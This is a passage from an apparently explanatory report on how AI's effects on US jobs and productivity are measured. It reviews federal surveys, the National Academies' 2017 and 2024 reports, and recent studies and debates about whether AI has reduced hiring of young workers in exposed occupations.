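| Annual Business Survey, next round | 2019 | 300,000 firms | Reasons for adoption and effects on workers |
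| Annual Survey of Manufactures | 2019 | 50,000 plants | Robots bought and in use |
| Annual Capital Expenditures Survey | 2019 | 50,000 firms | Spending on robots |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | 2023 | 1.2 million firms, in rotating groups | Use of AI in the past two weeks |

This effort began before the 2017 report. Census officials told GAO that the new questions belonged to a long-standing programme, and the bureau had asked manufacturers about advanced technology as early as 1988. But members of the committee helped to analyse the answers. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020), which Brynjolfsson co-wrote, presented the first results and showed that AI was rare and that larger firms were more likely to use it. A later analysis by Kristina McElheran and colleagues put the share of firms using AI below 6%, or about 18% when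 weighted by employment, because the firms using it tended to be larger.

Acemoglu, Haltiwanger and colleagues analysed the 2019 round. Firms that had adopted AI, robots or similar technologies said they needed more skilled workers, but reported limited or ambiguous effects on the number they employed. The bureau had asked only whether employment had risen, fallen or stayed the same, to spare firms the work of calculating a figure, so the answers cannot be added up to get a number of jobs.

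The bureau can match these surveys to its records of workers' jobs and earnings, which provides much of the data the clerical example requires. But the records come mainly from state unemployment insurance systems, and most states do not ask employers for a worker's occupation. So a researcher can see that people left a firm after it adopted AI, but not whether they were clerks.

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey is much faster, with results every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in producing goods or services. By December 2026, the share using AI was about a quarter, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. These two figures exaggerate the growth because the bureau widened the question in late 2025 to cover AI in any business function, and the share jumped from roughly 10% to 17%. The headline figure also doesn't distinguish a firm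 where one manager drafts e-mails with a chatbot from a firm that has automated its whole billing department.

### Was on-demand work really below 1%?

The committee estimated that online platforms directly involved less than 1% of the workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics provided a test of this estimate in May 2017, when it revived its Contingent Worker Supplement, a set of extra questions in the household survey. The Department of Labor had announced the revival in January 2016, so it was not a response to the report.

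The Bureau of Labor Statistics added four questions about short jobs that people find and get paid for through a website or app. The bureau's *Electronically mediated work* (2018) frankly describes how badly the questions worked. Interviewers asked about more than 46,000 people and recorded a "yes" for about 1,600 of them to the question on in-person work, the question on online work, or both. These 1,600 included a surgeon, a police officer and the vice president of a major bank. Many people had focused on the examples in the question, including one who said yes because they drove a car to work.

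Teams of five staff then reviewed the positive answers against job descriptions. They cut the positive answers from 826 to 184 for in-person work in a main job and from 917 to 167 for online work. The corrected estimate was 1.0% of total employment, close to the committee's figure. It could be too high, because the staff believed some false answers remained, or too low, because the questions covered a single week and only people the survey already counted as employed.

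The same survey gave no sign of a wider shift to insecure jobs. GAO's *Contingent Workforce* noted that 3.8% of workers did not expect their jobs to last, compared with 4.1% in 2005.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics replaced the four questions in 2023 and ran the supplement again in May 2025. It left the platform results out of its main release on the 2023 survey and promised to publish them later. A Federal Register (2026) notice proposed further changes for July 2026. In preparation, Kaplan, Walker and Narine (2026), in *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement*, tested questions covering a four-week period on 472 members of a paid web panel. They found 213 people who had done app-based work in the latest week and 30 more who had done it only earlier in the month. A one-week question would therefore have missed about one in eight of these workers. The researchers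 had recruited gig workers on purpose, so the results don't show how common such work is.

Other survey evidence suggests that platform work is now more common. Atkins, Brummet and Johnson (2026), in *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US*, estimated that 1.6% of adults had done it as their primary job in the past week, and 4.4% had done some in the past six months. If about six in ten adults have a job, the first figure is about 2.7% of employed people. Part of the difference from 2017 probably comes from using a different survey, so the true growth is uncertain. The committee was roughly right about the size of platform work at the time, and its expectation of growth also looks sound.

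### Measures from universities and companies

The AI Index comes closest to the AI progress index that the committee proposed. It began at Stanford University in 2017 as part of the existing One Hundred Year Study on AI, with Brynjolfsson on its first steering committee. Its annual reports cover research papers, investment, job advertisements and AI systems' test scores. They mainly present these measures in separate charts, which avoids having to decide how much weight to give each one but leaves agencies such as the Federal Reserve without a single figure to follow.

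The co-chairs followed up on the report more directly by scoring how suitable tasks were for machine learning. The committee had asked for better ways to match technical abilities to O*NET tasks. According to the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, ten people rated each of 2,059 work activities on a five-point scale, and the researchers combined the ratings into scores for 950 occupations. The scores measure how exposed each occupation is to machine learning, not how much workers use it. They also reflect what machine learning seemed suited to before large language models, so researchers would have to repeat the ratings to measure progress.

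The National Science Foundation, the report's sponsor, began awarding grants for research on work and technology in 2018. It had named "work at the human-technology frontier" as one of its main themes in 2016, before the report appeared.

Companies now provide some of the data the committee wanted. ADP rebuilt its monthly employment report in 2022 with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, using payroll records for more than 25 million workers. Researchers at the lab have since used such records to study young workers in jobs exposed to AI. AI companies can also observe directly how people use their systems. Handa and colleagues matched over four million conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. They classed 57% of this use as augmentation, such as learning or improving a draft, and 43% as automation.

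Payroll records show who lost a job but not whether the employer used AI. Chatbot conversations show which tasks people use the chatbot for, but not what happened to their jobs. Linking the two would require the kind of data centre the committee proposed, along with strong privacy protection. Companies also decide what data to release and can stop releasing it at any time.

### The condition of the official statistics

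Checking private data requires reliable official figures, which have become harder to produce. The committee had already noted falling response rates. About 90% of households answered the monthly survey in 2013, but fewer than 70% did by mid-2025. The White House proposed cutting the Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget by about 8% for 2026.

Even a full sample is too small for many questions about AI. The 2017 supplement covered about 46,000 employed people. Roughly one worker in 2,100 is an interpreter or translator, so a sample of that size would contain only about 22. If two of them lost their jobs, researchers couldn't tell whether it was due to chance.

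On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, after her bureau lowered its estimates of job growth for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence. The committee had cited a paper she co-wrote at the Census Bureau about adding independent contractors to the linked records.

Revisions of this kind are routine, because some employers report late. The October 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* raised the figures for August and September by a combined 84,000. Because of the dismissal, future commissioners may hesitate to publish unwelcome numbers, or the public may suspect them of hesitating. Either would damage statistics that researchers need in debates about AI.

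A government shutdown that autumn then prevented interviewers from carrying out the household survey for October 2025, leaving a permanent gap in the data that the bureau's tables mark with a dash. The survey returns to the same households in consecutive months, so researchers also cannot follow people from September to October or from October to November.

### Proposals to make employers report

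In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired, retrained or decided not to replace because of AI. At a House hearing, a witness instead proposed adding more detailed AI questions to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey and creating a federal database of tasks, according to Citizen Portal's *Witnesses press Congress to expand Census and BLS data*. An earlier bill, described in LegiPlex's *Workforce DATA Act of 2023* (2023), would have commissioned another National Academies study of how to measure automation, but it did not become law. The co-chairs' 2024 follow-up repeated the request for better tracking.

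Since March 2025, New York State has required employers giving notice of mass layoffs to say whether automation was a reason. By that summer, employers had filed hundreds of notices, and none had cited automation. AI may have played no part in those layoffs, but employers also had little reason to admit it if it had. Other employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better than blaming falling sales.

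Layoff notices would miss much of technology's effect on jobs even if every employer were honest. The firms that GAO visited mostly moved workers to other tasks or left posts empty when people quit. The Hawley–Warner bill does cover unfilled posts, but a manager would still have to judge how many people the firm would have hired without AI. Asking firms when they adopted a technology and what they use it for is more reliable, because they know the answer. Researchers could then estimate the effect on jobs by comparing adopters with other firms, provided the government also recorded workers' occupations.

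## The 2024 follow-up and the job market since

Congress asked for an update of the 2017 report almost two years before ChatGPT was released, in Section 5105 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021, the yearly law on defence policy. The National Academies appointed a new committee, which met in person in March 2023 and online nine times. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, is dated 2025 but came out on 21 November 2024.

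The National Science Foundation again paid for the study. Brynjolfsson, who had moved to Stanford, and Mitchell again co-chaired the committee. Haltiwanger and Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, also returned. The six new members included the labour economists David Autor of MIT and Lawrence Katz of Harvard, and Nela Richardson, chief economist of the payroll company ADP. Seven of the ten members were economists. The 2017 committee had included a sociologist, an anthropologist and other specialists in workplaces, but the new one had none. Acemoglu did not rejoin but helped oversee the outside review.

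### From counting jobs to valuing expertise

| Subject | 2017 report | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Human-level reading among the less likely advances | Language models already converse, summarise and write code; major advances "highly likely", timing unknown |
| Productivity | Weak figures, perhaps because of a lag | Large gains likely within a decade |
| Total employment | No forecast | No forecast; weaker demand for labour would probably reduce pay more than jobs |
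| Skills | Creativity, adaptability and interpersonal skill | The market value of particular kinds of expertise |
| Education | Schools should teach more flexibility | Much more retraining, with AI as a teaching tool |
| Tracking | New indexes, survey questions and data centres | Tracking in near real time, with new ways to share company data |

The 2024 committee's main concern had shifted from whether AI would eliminate jobs overall to how it would affect the value of workers' knowledge. The National Academies chapter on the workforce defines expertise as the knowledge or competency needed for a particular purpose. Expertise earns a premium only if the purpose is valuable and the expertise is scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2021 the median controller earned $131,000 and the median guard $31,500, because controllers need years of training.

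London taxi drivers show how technology can reduce that premium without reducing employment. They spend years memorising the city's streets, but ride-hailing apps gave the same knowledge to anyone with a smartphone. The number of cab drivers did not fall when Uber arrived, but their earnings fell by about 10%, a loss that doesn't show up in job counts.

The 2024 committee described three possible futures without giving their probabilities. AI could raise demand for elite experts while displacing workers with middling skills. It could help people with less formal training do work that now requires an expert. Or it could outperform people at nearly everything, which the committee thought unlikely in the near future, partly because of the technology's limitations, including failures of reasoning. That reason has weakened since the mathematical proofs of late 2026.

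The committee still refused to predict whether total demand for labour would fall. The National Academies summary also doesn't forecast which AI capabilities will arrive or when, how much new work will appear, what it will pay, or who will do it. Committee members admitted that the 2017 committee had expected driverless vehicles to spread soon and had not fully appreciated the problems of liability and insurance.

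They were harsher about Frey and Osborne, writing that "No such occupational apocalypse has come to pass." Frey and Osborne had given accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation at least a 97% probability of automation, but the committee found that employment in this group grew 19% in seven years, to 1.2 million. This growth is weaker evidence against the prediction than it looks, because the 1.2 million appears to cover only firms that sell these services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 1.5 million bookkeeping and accounting clerks alone. Such firms can grow just because other companies stop keeping their own books.

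On education, the committee proposed a "career roadmap" to show workers which skills employers wanted and where to learn them. It acknowledged that nobody had yet proved that teaching with language models improved learning. For tracking, it suggested exploring an independent non-profit organisation with a government charter to help companies and agencies share data, according to the National Academies' news release *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (Blatt, 2024).

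### What might double within a decade

The National Academies' 2024 committee discussed how much AI could raise the growth rate of productivity, or output per hour. The Congressional Budget Office expected productivity to grow by 1.4% a year, and the committee's chapter on productivity describes a rise to 3% or more as "not implausible". Bloomberg Law's *AI Could Double Productivity Within Decade, Top Researchers Say* (2025), an article about a webinar with the co-chairs, could be read as saying that output per hour itself might double. The summary adds to the confusion by applying the same figures to the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), which also depends on how many hours people work.

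If output per hour grew 1.4% a year, it would be 15% higher after ten years, and at 3% a year it would be 34% higher. Doubling it in ten years would take growth of 7.2% a year, about two and a half times the average during the internet boom of 1995 to 2005.

The committee's estimate starts from a rule that economists call Hulten's theorem. A technology's effect on the whole economy is roughly the share of the economy it affects multiplied by the productivity gain there. If AI applies to 20% of the economy and makes that part 25% more productive, the total gain is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. Spread over ten years, this adds about half a percentage point to annual growth.

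A bottleneck can remove most of that gain. Suppose all the affected work resembles an insurance office where one team drafts decisions on claims and another approves them. The drafters can handle 100 claims a day and the approvers 105. AI raises the drafters' capacity to 125, but the office can complete only 105. Output rises by 5% instead of 25%, and the gain for the whole economy falls from 5% to 1%, or a tenth of a percentage point a year.

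The drafters now have nothing to do for about a sixth of their time. The office can recover more of the gain by training them to approve claims or by moving them to other useful work, but both take time and money. This is why the National Academies committee emphasised what it called complements, such as training and reorganisation. It thought they might come faster than they did with electricity, because most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs.

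Besides the affected share, the size of the gain, the complements and the delays, the framework has four other factors: differences between firms, errors in measurement, changes in the pace of invention, and effects on outsiders, as when one firm profits only at another's expense. For example, a faster trading program can make large profits while producing almost nothing of value.

Estimates that use this approach vary widely. Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek expected generative AI to raise productivity by 18% over a decade. Acemoglu put the maximum at 0.66%, using existing estimates of exposure and of the gains on individual tasks. He thought even this might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. His figure is for total factor productivity, which counts capital as well as labour, but this explains only a little of the difference. The 2024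 committee, which Brynjolfsson co-chaired, cited both estimates and leaned towards the higher one.

### Total employment after 2017

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 146 million payroll jobs in March 2017 and 152 million in February 2020. Employers then cut about 22 million in two months as the pandemic spread, and unemployment reached 14.8%. Payrolls passed their old peak in 2022 and were about 158 million in 2025. Unemployment was 4.4% when the 2017 report appeared, 3.4% in early 2023 and about 4.5% in late 2025.

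These totals rule out mass unemployment but show little about AI's effect. Nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without AI, and the pandemic makes the earlier trend a poor guide to that number. The totals support the 2017 committee's distrust of forecasts of mass job loss. They give less support to its claim that the outcome was unpredictable, since an economist who had forecast modest growth would have been right.

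In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, calculated what share of workers would have to change occupation to restore the occupational mix of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The mix had changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and some of the change had begun before ChatGPT. They found no discernible disruption of the labour market as a whole.

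Serious trouble in a small group can have little effect on this measure. If a group makes up 2% of workers and a fifth of them move to other occupations, the measure rises by only 0.4 of a percentage point. Young people in office jobs could therefore be struggling without changing the measure much.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's monthly payroll records to follow individual workers by age and occupation. It compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI while controlling for shocks that affect a whole firm, such as the loss of a big customer. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell 16% relative to the less exposed. Employment among experienced workers remained stable.

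By June 2026 the gap had reached 19%, according to the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by the same three economists. It came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more young workers leaving. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist workers. The economists found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

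The 19% is a gap between two groups, not a fall in jobs. If young people's employment in less exposed occupations had grown by 5%, for example, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 15% in the exposed ones. Some young people who can't find work as programmers may also take less exposed jobs, which widens the gap by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other, without leaving them unemployed.

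The results are surprising given Brynjolfsson's earlier research with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which the 2024 committee cited. The three studied thousands of customer-service agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Productivity rose by 14% on average and by more than 35% among the newest and least skilled agents, but hardly at all among the most experienced. Gains like these might lead employers to want more novices, but they would need fewer if each novice could handle many more calls and the number of calls stayed the same.

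Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, reported that Brynjolfsson and Richardson were working on a live dashboard of entry-level jobs. The dashboard would provide some of the rapid tracking their committee had requested, though it would depend on one company's records.

### Interest rates or AI?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *The Trouble with Timing*, argued that the decline in young people's employment began too early for AI to be the main cause. Nearly half of the change in the payroll study had occurred by June 2023, only seven months after ChatGPT's release. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) identifies both as members of Google's economics team and gives their alternative explanation, that higher interest rates discouraged hiring. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised rates by more than five percentage points from March 2022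 to the summer of 2023.

The objection about timing is a good one, because the Census Bureau found that only 3.7% of firms were using AI in September 2023. Some employers may have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, and some staff may have used chatbots without telling anyone, but these seem unlikely to explain so large a change in seven months.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed occupations. In their August revision, the gap remained after they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and also after they removed technology firms and computer occupations, many of which had hired heavily during the pandemic. The gap kept widening after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024.

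The same revision gives some of the best reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks after controlling for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The economists now describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect.

Weak hiring is another, simpler explanation for young people's difficulties. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a labour market in which firms hire and dismiss few people. Experienced workers keep their jobs, but people looking for their first one depend on new vacancies. This explains why young people suffer more than older workers, but it takes further assumptions to explain why young people in AI-exposed occupations suffer most. If weak hiring is the main cause, the gap should close once hiring recovers.

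Surveys of graduates show little sign of a crisis. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined unemployment from June to August 2026 in the government's household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed barely changed the result. This does not contradict the payroll study, because the household survey counts a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop as employed.

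Evidence from abroad is also mixed. *Generative AI* (October 2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively had much the same total employment as others. European interest rates also rose sharply in those years, so the French figures cannot separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours two years after workers adopted AI, and their data were precise enough to rule out changes above 2%.

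AI has more likely than not reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, particularly since 2024, but its share of the 19% gap is unknown. This partly supports the 2017 committee's expectation that shifts between occupations would matter more than changes in total employment. The committee said less about age, which now seems to matter as much as occupation.

### Why losses may appear before new jobs

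In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that early payroll figures could look worse than the eventual result because they capture lost work sooner than new work. An established software company can start using AI to answer customers' questions almost at once, because it already has the product and the customers. An entrepreneur who uses AI to write a new program still has to test it, find buyers and build a business before hiring anyone.

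Esposito and Zhang found a similar pattern in the spread of computers. Between 1978 and 1998, firms that existed at the start lost 5.7 million jobs, while firms founded later gained 43.1 million and came to provide 42% of payroll employment. Old firms close and new ones open in any period, so these totals alone are limited evidence that computers caused the shift. When Esposito and Zhang compared industries, those more exposed to automation did lose more jobs at existing firms in the early 1980s, but the estimates of later gains at new firms were too uncertain to confirm that the gains occurred.

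In their economic model, paid hours fall much less when adoption is slower. If AI suddenly became 50% more efficient in its use of computing power, hours would fall by 4.6% at once and recover in about three years. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would fall by only 0.23% and recover in a little under seven. After fifteen years, hours are slightly higher than they would have been without AI, or slightly lower under a different assumption about how much leisure people want as they grow richer. The model assumes that new products continue to need human labour, so it cannot be used to test the fear that AI will do most of the new work as well.

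Official records of jobs gained and lost as workplaces open, grow, shrink and close show no clear link with exposure to language models up to the first quarter of 2026. Existing workplaces in more exposed industries lost slightly more jobs, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that these results are consistent both with their model's prediction for slow adoption and with AI having no effect.

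Esposito and Zhang cite some signs of new activity, including two studies in which firm creation rose by 10% to 20% more in industries where AI is most useful to founders. Many of these firms are small and may never employ many people. The 2017 committee argued that job gains are harder to foresee than losses. If Esposito and Zhang are right, gains are also harder to see after they begin, so even good current data could mislead a forecaster for several years.

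### Productivity so far

The 2024 committee found no detectable effect of AI on national productivity, which it attributed to low adoption. Official figures for productivity growth have since been stronger but erratic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, yet it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. With swings this large, an AI effect of half a percentage point a year could take many years to identify.

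The modest growth in output per hour over that year is also evidence that AI was not replacing workers on a large scale. If it had been, and companies had produced as much as before, output per hour would have risen quickly across the economy. But an effect confined to new hires in a few occupations could easily be too small to show up in the national figures.
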